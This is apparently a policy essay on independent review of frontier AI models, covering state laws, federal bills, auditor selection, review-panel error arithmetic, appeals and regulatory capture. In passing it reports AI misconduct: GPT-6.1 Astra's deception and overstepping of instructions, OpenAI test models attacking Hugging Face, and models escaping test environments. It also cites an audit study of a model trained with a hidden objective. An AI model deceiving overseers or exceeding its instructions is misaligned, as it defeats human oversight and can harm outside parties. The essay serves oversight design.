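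Using several evaluators would also guard against a blind spot in any one of them. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise, meant to be repeated, in which companies provided their most capable internal models. Relying on one evaluator makes it more likely that every company faces the same standard. But if METR's tests miss a dangerous ability, they will probably miss it at all five companies, and the five clean reports will wrongly look like independent evidence of safety.

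## What independent review of a dangerous model would require

Outside evaluators can work inside AI companies only with the companies' permission, and they can't stop a release. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, several observers praised the decision but objected that OpenAI had made it alone. Jackson called it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such decisions. The objection holds even if OpenAI judged well this time, because a company that loses customers whenever it waits has a reason to release the next doubtful model. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that outsiders need a way to see how companies make these decisions.

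An independent review would need reviewers whom the developer does not choose or pay. They would need access to the model, its training records and the staff who built it, and enough time and skill to use that access. Someone outside the company would need the power to delay or stop the model. The reviewers would have to publish their reasons and be protected from retaliation, and the developer would need a way to appeal. A second team would sometimes have to judge the same model to show how consistent the reviews are. Existing laws meet some of these requirements.

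### Laws and bills at the end of 2026

Three American states regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they will manage catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious incidents to the state.

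Among the American AI laws that DLA Piper (2026) compared in July, only the Illinois law required outside audits. From 1 January 2028, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party for an annual audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers in Illinois must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's risks (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). California has a similar disclosure rule, but a developer can satisfy it by reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

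California may soon go further. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and to let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

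Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models unless a model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help increase the supply.

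*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that check developers.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
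| Who reviews | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |

None of the three is law. Meanwhile, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

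### Choosing and paying the reviewer

In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. This rule excludes an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but it does less to keep an auditor independent if they want next year's contract, since the developer can hire someone else.

Anthropic's draft federal law has the same weakness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that it would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A commercial medical review board that charges for refusals as well as approvals still has a reason to please a client who might return.

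A regulator could charge every large developer a fee and assign the reviewers itself. America's national banks already pay for their own supervision and can't choose their examiners, although a bank can change supervisors by converting to a state charter. How reviewers are assigned matters more than who pays them. If a regulator licensed ten IVOs and one was lenient, developers who could choose might all go to the lenient one, whereas random assignment would give each developer a one-in-ten chance of getting it.

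The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem by using government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) leaves the choice between government and private assessors to policymakers, but notes that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors because there are only about five frontier developers. Licensing can still help by excluding unqualified firms. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, California recently enacted a law creating a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. However, a registry does not determine who chooses an auditor from it.

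### Seeing the model, the records and the staff

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that an evaluator who can only talk to a model may miss something that its training data would reveal.

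DLA Piper reports that the Illinois law entitles auditors to all the materials they need, although they must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The revised FRONTIER Act reportedly guarantees IVOs access from inside the companies. Bureau of AI points out that a reviewer who sees only what the company selects is external but not independent. A useful rule would therefore let reviewers ask for any record and require the company to give written reasons when it refuses. OpenAI's pilots already let some evaluators disclose such refusals.

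The evidence reviewers need also depends on what they have to decide. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an Illinois audit must evaluate whether the developer substantially complies with the law and assess its internal controls. Much of this involves checking whether the company follows its own framework. A company with a demanding framework could fail such an audit while a company with a vague one passes, even if its models are more dangerous. OpenAI's framework, for example, had no safeguards for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. An auditor could point out a gap like that, but compliance with a framework is not evidence that a particular model is safe.

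*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes three versions of a compliance review, from minimal to comprehensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond compliance. It proposes that auditors use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims, and it defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

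Readers could use these levels to judge how much weight to give an audit. At present, a company can use the term "independent evaluation" for both three days of questioning a chatbot and six months of work inside its training systems.

### Models that never leave the company

A review that begins when a company wants to release a model will miss models the company uses only internally. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A company can also use an unreleased model to write its software or train the next model, so the model's faults may spread to these before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

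Illinois deals with internal use mainly through reports. Large developers must regularly send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The company writes these summaries, so they are not an independent review. But LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that a developer's published framework must also cover internal use, so the annual auditor should be able to check whether the company follows that part of the framework. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to report on internal use.

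The SAFE AI Act would go much further by having government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. The start of internal deployment is harder to identify than a release date, because a model becomes more capable gradually during training and staff may start using early versions within days.

One workable rule would require a company to get a review before it first connected a model to the internet, let it change the company's own code or used it to help train a successor. The rule wouldn't cover a model that broke out of a sealed test, so reviewers would also have to inspect the test systems before dangerous experiments began. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, which could give reviewers time to keep up.

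### Time and skill

Illinois auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig. That requirement is hard to meet. An annual audit is also much too slow for decisions about individual models. OpenAI released or withheld three versions of GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026, and an annual auditor would have learned of all three decisions only after they were made. The audit can still show whether the company's internal reviews work, but decisions on each model need a separate, faster process.

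If models needed government approval before release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would have to keep pace with every frontier release. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement would only be as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. If CAISI is overworked, it will either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones after a quick look.

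To protect their time, reviewers could wait to start the review period until the developer has handed over everything they asked for. A company that answered late would then delay its own launch. Without such a rule, it could use up most of a thirty-day review by taking three weeks to supply the records.

### The power to delay or stop a model

Someone outside the company must have the power to block a model, though it doesn't have to be the reviewers. Otherwise a company that disagrees with a critical report can release the model anyway. The threat of a fine is a poor substitute. In Illinois the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, Carahsoft reports, and a developer large enough to need an audit has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

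Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release a model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under an emergency power, such as the one in California's recommendations, the company can release the model unless an official acts in time. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, published in June, relied on the courts. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, if an IVO found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a judge to block its release. A judge would give the developer a fair hearing, but the company might release the model before it took place. If the company published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, nobody could recall them.

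Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. One argument for keeping the power this narrow is that officials could use a broader one to punish a company they disliked.

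But the GPT-6.1 Astra case suggests that this threshold is too high. The model's deception and habit of overstepping instructions were worrying, but an official would have struggled to prove that they posed an imminent risk to 50 people. If OpenAI had wanted to release the model, the government probably could not have stopped it under Anthropic's draft.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism. A developer that helps write the limits on its reviewers' powers has a conflict of interest, whatever the final draft contains.

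A weakness of broader powers is that the standards for using them can be vague. Bureau of AI notes that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" is defined by the evidence needed to establish it. Two careful officials could read the same report and reach opposite decisions, as the ethics committees did over opt-out consent in the WHEAT trial. The law could reduce such disagreements by listing events that automatically lead to a short delay, such as a model escaping its test environment or the company failing to explain a dangerous result. Officials would still need to use judgment for longer bans.

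### Three reviewers and one model

Suppose three reviewers judge each model, and each reviewer misses 30% of dangerous models and objects to 10% of safe ones. The panel's accuracy depends on how many objections it takes to block a model and on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

If their errors are unrelated and any one of them can block a release, a dangerous model is released only when all three miss the danger, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. But a safe model is released only when all three approve it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so they wrongly block 27.1% of safe models.

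If two of the three reviewers must object to block a model, a dangerous model gets through when at least two miss the danger. If each reviewer misses it 30% of the time, the chance of this is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%. If each wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time, the chance of blocking a safe model is 2.8%.

| Rule | Dangerous models that get out | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
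| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must object | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 65.7% | 0.1% |
| Three reviewers who always err together | 30% | 10% |

The last row applies under any of the voting rules. If all three reviewers rely on the same misleading evidence from the company and always reach the same verdict, the second and third add nothing. They would still miss 30% of dangerous models even if they were all honest government employees with no tie to the developer. Independence from the developer removes a reason to give a biased verdict, but it can't correct a mistake that every reviewer shares.

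Real reviewers would probably share some of their errors. Suppose the company's evidence contains no sign of the danger in 20% of cases, so every reviewer misses it. In the other 80%, each reviewer independently has a 12.5% chance of missing it. Each still misses 30% of dangers overall, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30. If any one of the three can block, together they miss 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³, or about 20.2%, instead of the 2.7% they would miss if their errors were fully independent. Adding reviewers who rely on the same evidence could not reduce this below 20%, so adding one who collected new evidence might help more than adding a hundred who didn't.

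The reviewers should not all start from the company's safety report. One could design new tests before reading it, another could examine training records and interview staff, and a third could analyse the model's internal workings. They should write down their verdicts before they talk to each other. But they may then disagree because they saw different evidence, so a regulator that wanted to measure how consistent their judgment is would also have to give two teams the same evidence.

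The best voting rule depends on how bad each mistake is. If five of 100 models were dangerous, letting any one reviewer block a model would stop about one more dangerous model than a majority vote would, but it would also block about 23 more safe ones. That may be worthwhile if the danger is an epidemic and a wrong block delays a safe model by a few weeks. It would not be worthwhile if blocks were permanent, so a sensible law might let any single reviewer impose a short delay but require a majority for anything longer.

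### Published reasons and protection from retaliation

An Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of its audit within 30 days and send them to the state, Carahsoft reports. This is a good minimum, but the state should also see the full report, because a developer that chooses the redactions can remove embarrassing findings along with trade secrets. Reviewers should also publish their reasons for approvals so that outsiders can check whether similar models received the same treatment.

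People who report problems need protection at both the company and the reviewer. Company employees are often the first to know that a test went wrong. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois has strengthened developers' duties to handle internal reports. These protections would be most useful if they clearly covered conversations with an outside reviewer. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak after he communicated with METR, whatever the real reason, may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

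Outside reviewers can lose access or future contracts. Signatories to the European code promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test their models after release and publish their findings responsibly. AI developers could also follow a rule from financial regulation. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must announce the change and disclose certain disagreements with the former auditor, who must state whether it agrees with the company's account. Under such a rule, a developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, but the public would hear the strict evaluator's side.

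### Appeals

Reviewers will sometimes be wrong to block a model, so developers need a way to appeal. The SAFE AI Act would provide due process, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). How an appeal works matters as much as whether one exists, because a badly designed appeal can undo the review.

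When any one of the three reviewers can block a model, 2.7% of dangerous models get through. If a developer can appeal every block to three new reviewers with the same error rates, who decide by majority, the second panel lets through 21.6% of the dangerous models that the first one blocked. In total, 2.7% + 97.3% × 21.6%, or about 23.7%, of dangerous models are released. The appeal removes nearly all the benefit of the strict rule, for the same reason that a sponsor gains from taking a rejected study to another review board.

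If the second panel had to be unanimous to lift a block, 5.3% of dangerous models would be released and 7.3% of safe models would remain blocked. Both error rates are lower than a single reviewer's, but the system needs six people and depends on their errors being unrelated. A regulator could also limit appeals to cases in which the developer has new evidence or can identify a specific mistake. An outvoted reviewer, or an employee who knows that the file is incomplete, should also be able to request a second review of an approval.

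### Reviewing the same model twice

None of the state laws or federal bills seems to require duplicate reviews to measure consistency, and the Illinois law may reduce their number. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must list federal rules at least as strict as its own, and a developer that complies with those can satisfy the matching Illinois requirements. This saves companies from paying for the same work twice, but it also means nobody would learn whether a state auditor and a federal one would have agreed.

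There are so few frontier models that even a large review programme would give only an imprecise estimate of how often reviewers agree. If five developers each submitted four models a year and two teams separately judged each model, the programme would produce 20 pairs of verdicts a year. Agreement on 16 of them would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. Most of those models might also be easy to approve, in which case high agreement would be weak evidence that reviewers agree on hard ones.

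A regulator could learn more by comparing smaller judgments. For each model, both teams could separately record whether it had crossed a threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI research, and whether each safeguard was adequate. They could also review old files with the original verdicts removed. To measure correctness as well as consistency, the regulator could include models with planted faults, as Marks and colleagues did. The GAO ran a similar test with its surgical gel.

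The two review teams must not see each other's work, and the regulator should publish how often they agree. If they disagree about a model awaiting release, it would be safest to act on the stricter verdict until someone has examined the disagreement.

### Secrets and delay

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Patrick Hedger of the technology industry group NetChoice said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The worry is reasonable because a reviewer who visits several companies could carry ideas between them, and a spy might find it easier to recruit one evaluator than staff at five laboratories.

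Companies and regulators can reduce the risk without giving up independent review. Evaluators can work on the company's premises and computers, leave the model's weights there, and wait some time before joining a competitor. METR and Anthropic already work under arrangements of this kind. Companies and regulators have to weigh the remaining risk against the risk that a dangerous model is released because nobody independent examined it.

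Delay is a more serious objection, because delaying a safe model also delays its benefits. A model that can find security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and a month's delay leaves those flaws open for another month. Medical review is a discouraging precedent, since approvals for one low-risk American study took a median of 248 days. Reviewers can save time by starting during training and concentrating on what has changed since the last version. A fixed deadline would also help, provided that a model is not automatically approved when the review is unfinished.

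Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which would add to the delay, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. At the current pace, developers could release many new models before the main safeguards applied.

### Too few qualified evaluators

Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a frontier model safe. Supporters of private independent verification organizations (IVOs) see this as a reason to license several of them instead of leaving the tests to the government, because the science has to develop quickly. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, calls for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

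Competition among verifiers could produce better tests if the government chose the verifiers. If developers chose them, verifiers might compete on speed and leniency, as some medical review boards did. It is also hard to hold verifiers accountable for rare disasters, because a careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years before one caused visible harm.

Independent review would need fewer people than the objection implies. METR's team at Anthropic has six members. Three such teams at each of five developers would need 90 people. If each person cost $500,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $45 million. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop. Recruitment would still be hard, because the companies can pay their best researchers far more than $500,000, and six people may be too few for a large company. But lack of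 money is not a good reason to have no independent review.

A shortage of skilled people also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid, as Paul Christiano's roles at both CAISI and OpenAI show. A government that wants independent experts will have to train new ones as well as recruit from the companies.

### Capture of the regulator

A regulator can gradually come to serve the companies it oversees. Its staff may hope to work for them, depend on them for information, or start to see the world as they do. Barez worries that AI companies will capture third-party evaluation for their own benefit, and Anthropic's attempt to draft its own oversight law makes that worry more concrete.

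Governments can also have a stake in the verdict. The NIH funded the bird flu studies and ran the board that judged them. A government that uses AI for defence may want a powerful model badly enough to overlook its faults, and a politician could press reviewers to delay a company that supports the other party. Moving the final decision from the company to the government therefore replaces one conflict of interest with others that are less direct but still matter.

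Published reasons, fixed terms for senior reviewers and limits on taking jobs with developers would all help. So would keeping more than one regulator. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework so far, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written because it would have overridden many state laws. The three current proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could act if a federal agency became too friendly with developers.

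Several regulators would also raise more false alarms than one, for the same reason that three reviewers do. If ten states could each block a model, and each independently made the mistake of objecting to 10% of safe models, a safe model would have a 35% chance of getting past all ten. The states could limit this by sharing evidence and tests, but they would then share each other's mistakes.

### Developers in other countries

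The last objection is that strict review in one country will let developers elsewhere take the lead. An American agency can't stop a foreign company from releasing a model abroad, and anyone can download a model once its weights are public. International agreement also looks harder to reach than it did a few years ago. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how international meetings have shifted their focus from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

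The objection is strongest when a review is slow and the danger comes mainly from whoever is least careful. It is weaker for accidents inside a company's own systems, because a country that makes its developers test their containment properly is safer whatever other countries do. National rules can also apply to foreign developers that want to sell in the country. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to models on the European market wherever the developer trained them.

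OpenAI lost ground to its rivals when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would have lost less if a common rule had required all American companies to pass the same review. An international agreement could similarly reduce the disadvantage to cautious countries, if each could check that the others were complying. Auditors would then need to detect deception by governments as well as companies, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want to develop their highest level of assurance.
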